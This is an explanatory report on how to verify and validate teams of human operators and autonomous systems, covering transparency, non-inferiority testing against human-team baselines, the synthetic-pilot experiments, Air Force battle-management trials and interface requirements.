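# Testing whether operators can understand, predict and trace what autonomous systems do

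## Why the operator and the machine have to be tested together

Verification and validation checks that a system meets its specification and that the specification serves the actual need. An autonomous system chooses its own actions in situations its designers did not individually script, and a person usually directs or supervises it. Verifying and validating such a system has to include that person, because what the two achieve depends on how well the person can understand the system, predict its next action and find out afterwards why it acted as it did. Much of the published guidance on testing for this comes from military laboratories and aviation.

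Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, described a typical arrangement in which an operator supervises several unmanned vehicles guarding a base. Air Force, Army and Navy laboratories were building the controls. The operator can "call a play", which sets the vehicles a broad task and leaves software to plan the details, or can steer them by hand. The word operator also covers someone who works alongside a system instead of supervising it. The screens, alerts, controls and messages between person and machine form the human-machine interface, and every transfer of control, in either direction, is a handover. The operator and vehicles make up a human-autonomy team because they share a task and depend on each other. The National Academies also include common understandings and mutual trust among the elements of a team, and a patrol vehicle may not be able to meet that standard.

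Suppose the operator sets the vehicles to search the northern fence, and one leaves it and drives towards a car park. It may have detected an intruder, or it may have lost track of its own position. Without transparency, the operator will find it hard to judge whether to step in. Transparency is how far the interface lets the operator see what the system is doing, why, and with what confidence. Predictability, which is how well the operator can forecast what the vehicle will do next in that situation, also matters. If the detour ends badly, an investigator will want traceability, which is the ability to follow the action back to the inputs, rules and requirements that produced it.

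Operators have limited attention. Workload is the demand that a task places on an operator's attention and effort. An operator who uses that attention well has situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Calibrated reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

A system can be transparent without being predictable, or the reverse. A display may give the exact reason for the last turn but leave the operator unable to predict the next one, while an experienced operator may predict a machine's behaviour very well without ever seeing its reasons. Good human crews provide both transparency and predictability. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett gives the example of a pilot who tells a colleague that he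 will slow to manoeuvring speed if they hit turbulence. The colleague then knows the plan and what will trigger it, and will notice if they hit turbulence and the pilot doesn't slow down.

Some machines run by themselves without being autonomous in this sense. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), written by a working group of US defence laboratories, reserves the word automation for functions limited to the actions their designers gave them, typically predetermined responses to well-defined tasks. A gate that closes when a sensor trips is automated, whereas a vehicle that works out its own way round an unforeseen obstacle is autonomous. The strategy acknowledges that the two terms are still debated. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of the service's chief scientist, treats autonomy as highly capable automation, different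 only in degree. The disagreement has some practical importance because most research on how people cope with self-acting machines concerns automation, and its results apply more safely to autonomous systems if the difference is one of degree.

### Separate certificates for machine and crew

Aviation authorities traditionally certified the aircraft and qualified the crew separately. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, wrote in *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) that this was acceptable because the crew exercised nearly all the judgement in the system, so the standards for aircraft and crew were mostly independent. The Department of Defense quoted this argument in its strategy a year later.

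The older practice assesses the aircraft and the crew separately, which works because each assessment covers what the other assumes. The aircraft's certificate is an assurance that the machine will respond to commands within known limits, and the crew's licence is an assurance that they will give sound commands to such a machine. Once software makes some of the decisions, nobody can give either assurance on its own, because what the crew should do next depends on what the software has just decided, and how well the software performs depends on whether the crew lets it carry on, overrides it or misreads it. The Council concluded that even a method that worked for intelligent software would not be enough, because assessing the total system, including people and interactions, "requires another approach."

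In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) observed that test staff have long relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety assurance, both on the test range and in the field. An autonomous system makes many routine safety decisions that operators used to make, even during trials, when its software probably still contains major bugs. Designers also used to make a reasonable guess at how people would use a system, and left tactics and training until long after they had settled the basic design. But software that interacts with people on its own has assumptions about those people built into it. Haugh and colleagues therefore count tactics and training as part of the design, and say testers must verify them much earlier. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and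 colleagues likewise wanted verification to include transparency and scenario-based training.

### In, on and out of the loop

How much the operator matters to a test depends on how the designers have divided decisions between person and machine. Engineers describe this division by the person's place in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system may gather information and recommend a course, but it waits for a person to decide. With a human on the loop, also called supervisory control, the system carries out the whole function by itself while the person sets goals, watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the software acts without guidance and nobody can stop it. The U.S. Air Force's example of this last arrangement is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, which detects an impending crash, takes control at the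 last possible instant, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot with the wings level.

These labels apply to individual functions rather than whole vehicles. The guard vehicles in the earlier example might plan their routes with the operator on the loop but still need the operator's decision before challenging an intruder. The arrangement can also change during a mission as control passes back and forth between operator and machine. Law and policy restrict the choice for some functions, especially the use of weapons.

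"Out of the loop" also describes a state of mind. An operator who is formally on the loop, with every right to intervene, may be slow to notice that something has gone wrong and then slow to work out what. The U.S. Air Force traced this condition to interfaces that give little feedback, to the shift from active to passive processing of information, and to the task of monitoring, which people do poorly because their vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes. An on-the-loop design therefore relies on the operator to intervene but also makes intervention less likely, and this weakness has led to aviation accidents.

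A decision aid that is usually right may not make its user right more often. According to the Air Force's review of the research, people fold the aid's recommendation into their own view of the situation, so a faulty recommendation makes mistakes more likely, and the decision can take longer because there is one more thing to consider. Aids that criticise a decision after the person has made it work much better. The same computer, with the same knowledge of the problem, can thus help or harm depending on when the operator receives its output, and testing the software or the operator alone would not reveal this. The Air Force concluded that testers should judge such systems on combined human and machine performance. The evidence came largely from aircraft automation and decision aids, and the Air Force only anticipated similar problems with more autonomous systems, but nothing in the way these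 problems arise gives reason to expect fewer of them there.

### The gaps identified in 2015

The Defense Department's working group named human-machine communication as one of four challenges in testing autonomous systems, together with state-space explosion, unpredictable environments and emergent behaviour. State-space explosion means that a system may face too many combinations of conditions for any programme to test. Twenty yes-or-no conditions make about a million combinations, and forty make about a trillion. If the system's decisions also depend on past events, the order of those events multiplies the cases again. Other decision-makers in the environment add more cases, as does emergent behaviour, which is the unintended consequence of interactions between parts or between systems.

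The difficulty over communication follows from these other difficulties. The group said certification had so far managed without trust because simulation and testing covered every operational situation that could arise. Where that is impossible, some of the confidence has to come from the operator's dealings with the system, and the Department of Defense asked how engineers could define requirements for transparency and for the human-machine system. The group's account overstates past testing. In a later passage, the group itself called it a misguided assumption that anyone tests current software exhaustively; developers use quality steps, checklists and verification practices to raise confidence in it. Some confidence must still come from the operator's dealings with the system, and the case for this is arguably stronger, since operators must have been covering for untested situations all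 along.

The group first found that autonomous systems lacked common, clear and consistent requirements to test against, and that the requirements that did exist were not in a form anyone could verify. A tester can hardly report that an interface has failed without a written requirement for what it had to achieve. The measures still needed included the effectiveness of human-automation interaction, for instance its effect on workload and situation awareness, and "System performance relative to that of a human operator".

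The group also found that certification relied on the operator in a way nobody had examined. Brittle software works well in the situations its designers planned for but fails outside them. Certifiers often assumed that the operator would make up for this by monitoring the system, shutting it down when necessary and recovering it after a failure. That assumption becomes harder to sustain as behaviour grows more complex and as vehicles go where contact with the operator is intermittent. If an operator had contact with a vehicle only every ten minutes, for example, they could not rescue it from a mistake that took one minute to unfold.

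Recovery can be automated instead of left to the operator. In run-time assurance, which the Department of Defense recommended for the most demanding systems, a certified monitor checks the behaviour of the complex software against a set of fixed constraints. If the software breaks a constraint, or is about to leave too little time for recovery, the monitor switches control to a simpler component whose behaviour engineers have already verified. This moves much of the burden of proof to a part small enough to analyse. The operator still needs testing, because the monitor enforces only the constraints that somebody thought to write down. A vehicle that stays within all of them may still search the wrong fence, and the operator has to notice. The operator must also understand the switch, particularly when control then returns to a person, as it does in the F-16. The group still wanted verification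 to take account of interfaces, human performance and operator training.

This leaves open how good the team has to be. A natural aim is for people and autonomous systems together to do at least as well as an all-human team at the same task, which requires measuring how well the human team does. The 2015 wording is close to this, but it compares the system with a single human operator, who has no teammates to coordinate with. *Autonomy Science & Technology Strategy* (Overholt and Kearns, 2014) set the Air Force Research Laboratory the goal of "highly effective human-machine teaming". That goal is easier to agree with, but it is much harder to show that a team has failed to meet it, because it names no baseline.

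### The position ten years later

As late as 2021, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues wrote in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* that the human-machine teams the department was developing had never undergone test and evaluation. Development of the hardware continued. In July 2025 the U.S. Air Force reported flying autonomous aircraft alongside crewed fighters, and in a test of one such aircraft, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, pilots managed the autonomous platforms in simulated combat, according to Aerospace America.

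The fullest official guidance is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). In it, the department admits that models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature." It also repeats an old complaint that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. It is blunter about safety than it was in 2015, stating that when a system takes physical action without human control, responsibility and risk shift from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

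The guidebook is deliberately limited in scope. The department wrote it as guidance, not a directive, mainly for independent government teams that test military systems during development. It covers systems that act physically in the world, including those that team with people, and excludes commercial systems, the automation of tasks on human-operated equipment, and decision aids that do not physically act. That last exclusion is unfortunate for operators, because some of the best evidence that sound software can produce a worse decision comes from decision aids. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, promised to update the text as methods develop, and its page about the guidebook lists human-machine teaming among the specific challenges of testing autonomy.

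Testers therefore have a fairly clear account of the problem but no finished set of measures for it. The 2015 working group advised putting in most of the effort before the completed system reaches the test range, because testing becomes harder when engineers have done less verification during design.

Engineers first set the standard the team must meet and write requirements for the interface. They then search for interaction faults by analysis and check the displays and records against what the system actually did. They bring in operators only after these checks, to measure what the operators know, predict and accept, to compare interface designs by experiment, and to rehearse handovers and rare failures. Realistic trials come last. The engineers add the results to the earlier evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use, and an authority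 uses this case to decide whether to accept the system.

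## Setting a standard based on human teams

A requirement that people and machines together should do "as well as a human team" cannot be tested until someone specifies the task, the measure, the human team and how large a shortfall still counts as a match. The human-team baseline is the measured performance of an all-human team on the same task, and the non-inferiority margin is the largest shortfall against that baseline that still counts as matching it. Drug trials use such a margin when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the old one and only has to be about as effective. Autonomous vehicles often have a similar advantage. For example, a service may buy them to spare people a dangerous patrol, and be content if the patrol is done no worse.

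### Choosing the task, the measure and the human team

For the vehicles guarding a base, the task might be a night patrol of the northern fence, with planted intruders, stray animals and a broken sensor. Both teams must get the same scenarios, information and time limits. They don't need the same number of people, since the purpose of buying the vehicles may be to replace four guards with one operator and three vehicles.

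The choice of measure can decide the result. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* compared teams of three operators, who shared control of three drones, with a single operator who controlled all three using a software toolkit. The participants were eight men with four to eight years' experience of operating military drones. The teams missed 1% of the vehicles entering and leaving the watched area, and the single operator missed 3%. But the teams reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, against 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, against three and a half for the single operator. The single operator might therefore fail a test based on missed vehicles but would easily pass one based on duplicate reports, so testers have to name the deciding measure before they collect any data. If they combine several outcomes into one score,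 they also need separate limits on the outcomes that should never be traded away. Otherwise, a patrol could make up for a missed intruder by finishing early.

The human team is harder to specify. The Department of Defense recommends a method it calls human performance standards. Testers take the training and proficiency standards that a service already applies to its operators and use them as benchmarks for the autonomous system in similar missions. The standards cover how proficient an operator must be, how well people perform the key tasks, and whether they can complete those tasks in operational conditions. The department also wants testers to keep assessing operators' proficiency as missions change. The method is attractive because commanders understand the standards and the services already maintain them.

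The department admits that the method assumes relevant human standards exist, "which may not always be the case." It also acknowledges that some standards are subjective and need an expert to interpret them, which makes results less consistent, and that human measures may be difficult to adapt to a machine with new kinds of capability. Tools for applying the method are still in development. The guidebook's account of the method requires systems to meet or exceed the human baseline but gives no margin and no rule for how many teams to test. A proficiency standard also usually sets the minimum for one person, and a crew whose members all barely meet it may perform well below the typical crew. Existing standards can help testers choose tasks and decide who is qualified to take part, but testers still have to run human teams through the scenarios and record how they perform.

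### Setting the margin and counting the teams

Suppose a patrol score runs from 0 to 100. A testable requirement might then read: "On the agreed night-patrol scenarios, the average score of teams with one operator and three vehicles shall be no more than 6 points below that of qualified four-person patrols, with one-sided 95% confidence." Baseline trials have shown a standard deviation of 12 points between teams, so about two-thirds of teams score within 12 points of the average.

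The authority accepting the system will tolerate a 5% chance of passing one whose true shortfall is the full 6 points. It also wants an 80% chance, known as the power of the trial, of passing a system that truly equals the human teams. The number of teams needed in each arm is

n = 2 × σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation and d is the margin. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% error and the 80% power. The factor of 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both arms. The calculation is 2 × 12² × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 6² = 49.5, which means 50 human teams and 50 mixed teams.

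After the trial, the testers work out how large the true shortfall could plausibly be. With 50 teams in each arm, the one-sided 95% limit lies about 4 points below the observed difference. Mixed teams that average 1 point below the human teams therefore pass, because their true shortfall could be about 5 points, but mixed teams that average 3 points below fail, because theirs could be about 7.

Under an ordinary significance test, a developer could benefit from running a weak experiment. A small trial with scattered scores will usually show no significant difference, which the developer can then report as equality. A non-inferiority test instead requires the developer to show that the system is not worse than the human baseline by more than a set margin. Small trials tend to fail this test because they leave a wide range of plausible shortfalls. With ten teams per arm and the same margin,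 a system exactly as good as the human baseline would have only about a 30% chance of passing.

The number of teams needed depends heavily on the margin. Halving the margin from 6 points to 3 raises the requirement to 198 teams per arm. With the 6-point margin, the trial needs 112 teams per arm to keep its 80% power if the mixed teams are really 2 points worse than the human ones, a difference the authority has said it would accept, but only 28 if they are really 2 points better. Developers with a mediocre system therefore have a reason to ask for a generous margin, and the authority should set the margin before anyone has seen the scores.

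No formula gives the right margin, so it has to be based on the mission, for instance on how many extra intruders a commander would accept in return for keeping three guards off the fence. The margin should also be much smaller than the benefit that a good human team provides, or the test will pass teams that have lost most of that benefit. If the first system has to come within 6 points of the human teams, and each later system within 6 points of the one before it, the third may be 18 points below the human teams even though each system passed its trial. Testers should therefore compare later systems with the original human baseline.

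Published team experiments are mostly much smaller than this. The best-known ones on mixed human and machine crews used a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and had ten teams in each arm. With the spread in the worked example, ten teams per arm could reliably test only a margin of about 13 points, more than a full standard deviation. The experiments are small partly because sessions are long. According to *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, a session in that simulator took about six and a half hours, so a hundred teams would need about 650 hours.

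Larger samples are possible when participants need no special skill. *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams* compared 63 pairs of people with 288 pairings of a person and a machine, using participants recruited online and paid £5 each. With the spread in the example, samples of that size could test a margin of about 4 points. However, few services would accept a baseline set by people recruited this way, and a hundred teams of qualified operators are far harder to find.

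Testing the same people in both arms can reduce the number of teams needed. If a group's scores with and without the machine correlate at 0.5, 25 groups tested twice can replace the hundred separate teams. The experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* used a repeated design. Each participant monitored four software agents at four levels of autonomy, from a manual level where the agents gave no help in identifying objects to a level where they acted and the person could overrule them. The order of the levels rotated between participants so that practice would not favour any one level. A repeated design suits a comparison of the same operator with and without a machine. It is harder to use when the machine replaces a team member, because somebody sits out half the trial and what a crew learns in one arm may carry over to the other.

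### The synthetic pilot

The most direct comparison of human and mixed teams comes from a project that put a software pilot, built by the Air Force Research Laboratory, in a crew with two people. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports the full results, and *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) is the journal account. The crew flew a simulated aircraft and photographed targets, communicating by text. A navigator planned the route, the pilot controlled height, speed and heading, and a photographer set the camera and negotiated with the pilot over how high and fast to fly. Each of the 30 teams flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

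Ten teams had the synthetic pilot, ten had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten had a pilot from the research staff who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Cooke and colleagues called the staff pilot the expert. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets. Efficiency at targets reflects how quickly a team got a good photograph after reaching a target.

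| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 (94) | 249 (95) | 398 (95) |
| Pilot's own score | 608 (289) | 765 (95) | 854 (68) |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 (158) | 866 (120) | 939 (58) |
| Rated quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 (0.42) | 2.26 (0.69) | 3.17 (0.62) |

McNeese and colleagues concluded that the synthetic teams performed as well as the all-human novice teams on the overall mission but processed targets less efficiently. The claim of equal mission performance rests on a test that found no significant difference (p = 0.178), which does not show that the teams were equal. With ten teams per arm and standard deviations of about 95 points, the experiment could reliably have ruled out only a shortfall of about 105 points or more. The synthetic teams trailed the expert teams by 104 points, so accepting a margin that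 wide would come close to treating novice teams as equal to expert ones. However, the synthetic teams scored 44 points higher than the novices, so they are unlikely to be much worse on this measure.

Part of that lead may come from how Cooke and colleagues handled faults. In four of the fifty synthetic missions, the software pilot stopped interacting with its teammates, even when their messages were clear and on time. The researchers treated those scores as missing and estimated them from the rest of the data. That is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but in an acceptance test the pilot's failure to respond is part of the result. Scoring the four missions as zero would lower the synthetic average to about 270 and roughly halve the lead.

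Teams with an expert pilot, who asked the right question at the right time, scored an average of 149 points, or 60%, more per mission than teams with a novice pilot. A synthetic team that matches the novice teams therefore falls well short of the expert teams, and whether it is "as good as a human team" depends on which humans the testers chose. The gap also helps testers set a margin. Half a standard deviation, the proportion used in the patrol example, would be about 48 points here, so a synthetic team could fall short of the expert teams by nearly a third of what the expert pilot added and still pass.

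Averages also don't show how erratic the software was. The synthetic pilot's scores had three times the standard deviation of the novices' scores, so it must sometimes have flown very badly. A service that can tolerate a slightly lower average may not be able to tolerate such flights, so it could also require that no more than a stated share of missions fall below a minimum score.

The synthetic and novice teams worked differently, even where their totals were similar. Good teams share information before anyone has to ask for it. Teams with the synthetic pilot sent fewer status updates than the novice teams (14.9 against 19.3 on average) and repeated their requests more often. The people working with the synthetic pilot also had to adapt to it. Cooke and colleagues gave them model messages to follow, told them not to assume that the pilot was a native speaker of English, and warned them that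 cryptic abbreviations or a misspelt place name might confuse it. The novice human teams had no such restrictions. An operational trial would need to count the training and effort this adaptation takes as a drawback of the system.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, compare this experiment with an earlier one and a later one. In the earlier experiment, all 20 teams had three human members, but in half of them the navigator and photographer believed that the pilot was a machine. Those teams planned less and were less efficient at the targets, although the pilot was an ordinary participant who could write anything. These teams also liked the pilot more and felt a lower workload. A mixed team may fall short of the human baseline partly because of what people believe about machines, so better software alone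 might not close the gap.

The later experiment had 20 teams and ten missions, with a researcher imitating the limited vocabulary of the synthetic pilot. The teams faced display failures, failures of the pilot's understanding and, in the final mission, a cyber-attack. Mission scores and efficiency improved with practice. Over the missions the teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's failures of understanding, and they coped badly with the attack. The experiment had no all-human comparison group, so it cannot show whether a human crew would have coped better. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of the wider research, reports that mixed teams score lower than human ones on coordinated awareness and struggle to reorganise when something new happens. However, it relies on studies of remotely piloted aircraft, so it may add little evidence independent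 of these experiments.

### Comparing the team with each member alone

Before the synthetic pilot joined a human crew, it flew 120 test runs with simple software agents in the other two seats. It averaged 889 in those runs, well above the human novices' 765, but only 608 with human teammates. A developer who tested it only with software agents would have reported that it was better than a novice pilot, and a service that bought it on that basis would have got a pilot worse than a novice. This is direct evidence that a machine's score without human teammates does not predict its score with them.

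A comparison with people alone can also mislead. Suppose an operator classifies 70% of contacts correctly, the software classifies 90% correctly, and the two together manage 80%. The combination beats the operator by 10 points, so a report could truthfully say that the software improved human performance. But the operator also made the software's results worse, by overruling it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Testers can show that the combination adds something only if it scores higher than its better member, so they need results for the people alone and the machine alone, in addition to the human-team baseline. The human-alone result also shows how well the people would perform if the machine failed.

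*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, artificial intelligence (AI) alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to fall short on decision tasks but were more promising on tasks that involved creating content. They also did better when people alone outperformed the AI alone, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers work.

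These averages cover very different tasks, most of them far removed from guarding a base, and a particular team may do much better. The search covered January 2020 to June 2023, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced by the Living Library, so the experiments used older models than a service would buy today. Newer models will not necessarily improve these results. If combinations do best where the person is the stronger member, software that overtakes people at a task may raise the combined score but make it harder for the person to add anything.

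The U.S. Air Force's experiments since 2025 illustrate the difficulty. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software companies spend about two weeks building tools with battle managers, who decide which aircraft and other forces should do what. The tools are decision aids that recommend plans for a person to choose from, so the results apply only to the planning part of an autonomous system's work.

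Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*) that average decision time fell sevenfold in the first event, in June 2025. In the second, according to the Department of War, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Their accuracy was "on par" with people's, and in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than a commander can read. A person or a program still has to choose among them, and the software's speed does not show how well that choice is made.

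Seven teams of developers took part in the third event, with American, Canadian and British operators. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%. The gap is so wide that the software was very probably better at this task, but the comparison is between the best tool and typical people, and the account doesn't give the number of human teams or the spread of their results. The simulation could not fully include the weather, so people simulated it by hand, announcing closed airfields and delays.

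None of those percentages measures how well people and machines perform together. One participating officer called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, which suggests that people can improve them, but a test would have to score the plans after people had finished working on them. Frost predicted that human-machine teams would outperform any person or machine working alone. If the best tool's output is valid 97% of the time without human help, a team using it could beat it by at most 3 percentage points on that measure, but could score much lower. The comparison might favour the team more if it used harder problems or scored the quality of the plan that the commander finally chose.

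Reports from 2026 have not filled the gap. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes faster decisions and better teaming in another battle management experiment. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes an event in which a Space Force officer led a crew that worked with Air Force battle managers. The organisers collected workload data, and Frost said that a well-designed team can free an operator's mental resources. Faster decisions and a lighter workload are useful, but they do not show that the decisions were better than the machine's own.

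The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) judged that teams of people and AI will not outperform people or AI alone unless the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. These conditions concern the operator and the interface more than the power of the software, and testers can measure what operators know and accept separately from the team's score. The report also held that people should generally have authority over the AI, both for ethical reasons and because AI would remain inadequate by itself in many complex and novel situations.

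A service may therefore have good reason to field a human-machine team that scores lower than the machine alone. If the patrol vehicles earn 90 points by themselves on ordinary nights and 86 with an operator who approves every challenge, human authority lowers the score by 4 points. That loss may be justified if the operator prevents a disaster on an unusual night, but the trial can show this only if it includes some unusual nights. Where law or safety rules out running the machine alone, simulation can provide its score.

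### Whether a human team is the right comparison

Some of the disagreement over how to judge these systems comes from the word "team". In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) argue that people relate to a machine differently once they depend on it closely. A pilot trusts an autopilot with his life and thinks of it as part of the aircraft's controls. He would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced his wingman on a dangerous mission, wondering whether it would help him when he needed it. Lyons and colleagues see the autopilot as a tool and the drone as a potential teammate, and they look to human teams for the qualities such a machine needs, including shared goals and a habit of passing on information before anyone asks. The National Academies' committee likewise saw significant value in treating people and AI as a team, since this draws attention to how they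 communicate and coordinate.

The objection is that a human teammate is the wrong model for a machine. A planner that can produce thousands of options in an hour is unlike any crew member, and making it act like one could waste what it does best. The model may also give people false expectations. The synthetic pilot is an example of the problems imitation can cause. Its designers built it on a framework that reproduces human mental processes such as memory retrieval, and gave it a vocabulary of 58,000 words, close to the size of a person's. It could handle some misspelt and badly formed messages, but it had trouble with the wide range of ordinary language, which is why its teammates needed the model messages. A plain form for entering each target's name, height and speed might have served the crew better.

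This is a strong objection to designing machines to resemble people, but it does not apply to the baseline, which measures results. A patrol score counts intruders found and false challenges made, whether the vehicles talk to the operator like colleagues or only display a map. A designer who rejects the idea of teamwork altogether can still build a tool and try to beat the human team with it.

A standard based on human teams works only if testers don't grade the machine on how closely it resembles a human teammate. Human crews that volunteer information tend to do better, but requiring the machine to send a certain number of unprompted messages would penalise a good display, because an operator who can already see the information on a screen doesn't need the messages. Message counts and teamwork ratings are best used only to help explain why a team failed.

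A human baseline can also be too low. If people produce valid plans 48% of the time, software that matches them will be wrong more than half the time, and the authority would do better to demand an absolute standard or a clear improvement. A human baseline also gives no useful figure for failures that ordinary human crews would almost never record. In the cyber-attack on the simulated aircraft, for example, the pilot flew to a site known to be a threat and told the crew that it was somewhere else. The authority has to set its own limit for such failures and state it separately from the margin.

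## Writing requirements for the interface

An authority can learn from a patrol score that the operator and vehicles did worse than a four-person patrol, but engineers can't tell from the score what to fix. They need written requirements for the interface, which start from a list of the information the operator and vehicle must have about each other.

### From a task to a list of needs

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues' interdependence analysis is a way to draw up that list. The analyst splits a task into steps and works out who can do each step and who can support whoever does it. The analyst then uses this to work out what the operator and machine must each be able to observe and predict about the other, and what each must be able to direct the other to do.

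Take a small part of the night patrol, in which a sensor on the northern fence trips and a vehicle goes to look.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can support it | What the operator needs | What the vehicle needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | Vehicle or operator | Each can cover for the other | To observe whether the vehicle has the alarm and whether its camera works | To observe whether the operator has acknowledged the alarm |
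| Drive to the spot | Vehicle | Operator, who knows which ground has flooded | To predict the route and arrival time, and direct the vehicle round bad ground | To observe which areas the operator has closed |
| Decide whether it is a person | Operator | Vehicle, with close-up pictures and its own estimate | To observe the pictures and the software's confidence, and direct the camera | To predict how long the operator will take, and ask for an answer |
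| Challenge the person | Vehicle, by loudspeaker, once the operator agrees | Operator | To predict what the vehicle will do if the person runs, and direct it to stop | To observe the operator's decision |

Each entry in the last two columns can become a requirement. Any design team would think of putting the route on a map. The flooded ground is easier to miss, because the vehicle can drive to the spot without help and the operator's knowledge only matters on a wet night. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from military planning, in which a user wanted to override the software's analysis because a dry creek bed on the route might be impassable after three days of rain. The guide, written largely at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, turns published research on human-machine teams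 into requirements that engineers can adapt.

The entry about the camera is there because the operator needs to be told when the vehicle's camera fails, so that they can watch the same stretch of fence through a fixed camera instead.

Designers can easily forget the vehicle's column. A vehicle waiting for a decision may need a signal that the operator is busy with another vehicle. McDermott and colleagues include a requirement that the system understand and predict what its human teammates will do. That requirement is demanding for a patrol vehicle, but a button marked "wait" might meet most of the need.

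The analysis depends on the analyst correctly judging who can do what. An operator who is able to check every route may not have time when three vehicles are out. McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role, for about 90 minutes each, so that the views of one or two don't skew the result. They suggest asking about past events and anomalies as well as routine work, which should reveal some of the support that people give one another without thinking of it as part of the job.

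### What the display has to show

Once the analyst knows that the operator must understand a detour, someone has to decide what information that takes. Chen and colleagues' situation-awareness-based transparency model sorts the information into three levels. Suppose a vehicle leaves the fence for the car park:

- Level 1 covers the system's current state and plans. The map could show a line from the vehicle to the car park, labelled "Leaving fence to inspect car park".
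- Level 2 covers its reasoning. Beside the line, the display could show the thermal picture that prompted the detour, with the caption "Moving heat source, 60 metres".
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes and uncertainty. The display could add "Arrives in 30 seconds. Person 70%, animal 30%. Fence unwatched for 3 to 5 minutes."

An operator who sees only the level 1 label knows where the vehicle is going but can't tell an intruder from a faulty sensor. The estimate of how long the fence will go unwatched may matter most, because it measures the downside of the detour. The model helps a designer notice what a display leaves out, but not decide how much an operator should see at once. Experiments have to establish whether each addition improves decisions.

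McDermott and colleagues use the word observability for much the same thing, and group their requirements under the system's reliability, its current activity and its intentions. The system has to report its goals, progress and difficulties, show intermediate results in a form people can follow, and give its projections with their uncertainty. It also has to explain its errors and show how well it has performed in similar conditions. On a frosty night, for instance, an operator would want to know that in the cold the software often mistakes foxes for people.

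In July 2017, MITRE took part in an evaluation that tried out these ideas on Advanced IMPACT, prototype software for directing several unmanned vehicles by calling plays. In the terms of the transparency model, the display covered the current state fairly well but left out much of the reasoning. When an operator called a play, a green progress bar and a short description showed what the software was working on. But plays that the software had started by itself appeared in the list without a reason, and the operator had to investigate why. The display also didn't show why the software couldn't meet preferences the operator had set. As with the camera in the patrol example, a vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed.

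These findings came from asking people about a prototype, so they don't show how often the missing reasons led to a bad decision. But the method takes few resources and gives designers specific things to change. McDermott and colleagues first used a written questionnaire, but the answers became shorter and less useful as it went on, so they now recommend an interview.

### Making general requirements specific

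For predictability, the guide requires the system to make clear its goals, abilities and limitations, including which actions it cannot accomplish, and to present its intentions prominently enough for the operator to notice. The system's behaviour must also be consistent and effective, and must match the operator's expectations "under all circumstances".

That last requirement is too strong. Nobody can test all circumstances, and an operator's expectations are sometimes wrong. If the operator expects a vehicle to drive straight through a flooded ditch, it should go around the ditch and then report why. The requirement is more sensible if it covers only named situations and operators with a set amount of training.

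McDermott and colleagues expect engineers to rework their requirements in this way. They wrote the requirements in general terms, often with several ideas in one sentence, to suit anything from a vehicle to a planning aid. In their top-down method, the engineer starts with a general requirement and uses the interviews to make it specific. For an autonomous telescope, "redirect the automation's tasks" becomes two requirements, that the operator can change the scan pattern and that the operator can step in if the telescope starts to close its dome. For the patrol, it might become a requirement that the operator can close an area of ground and see a new route within 5 seconds.

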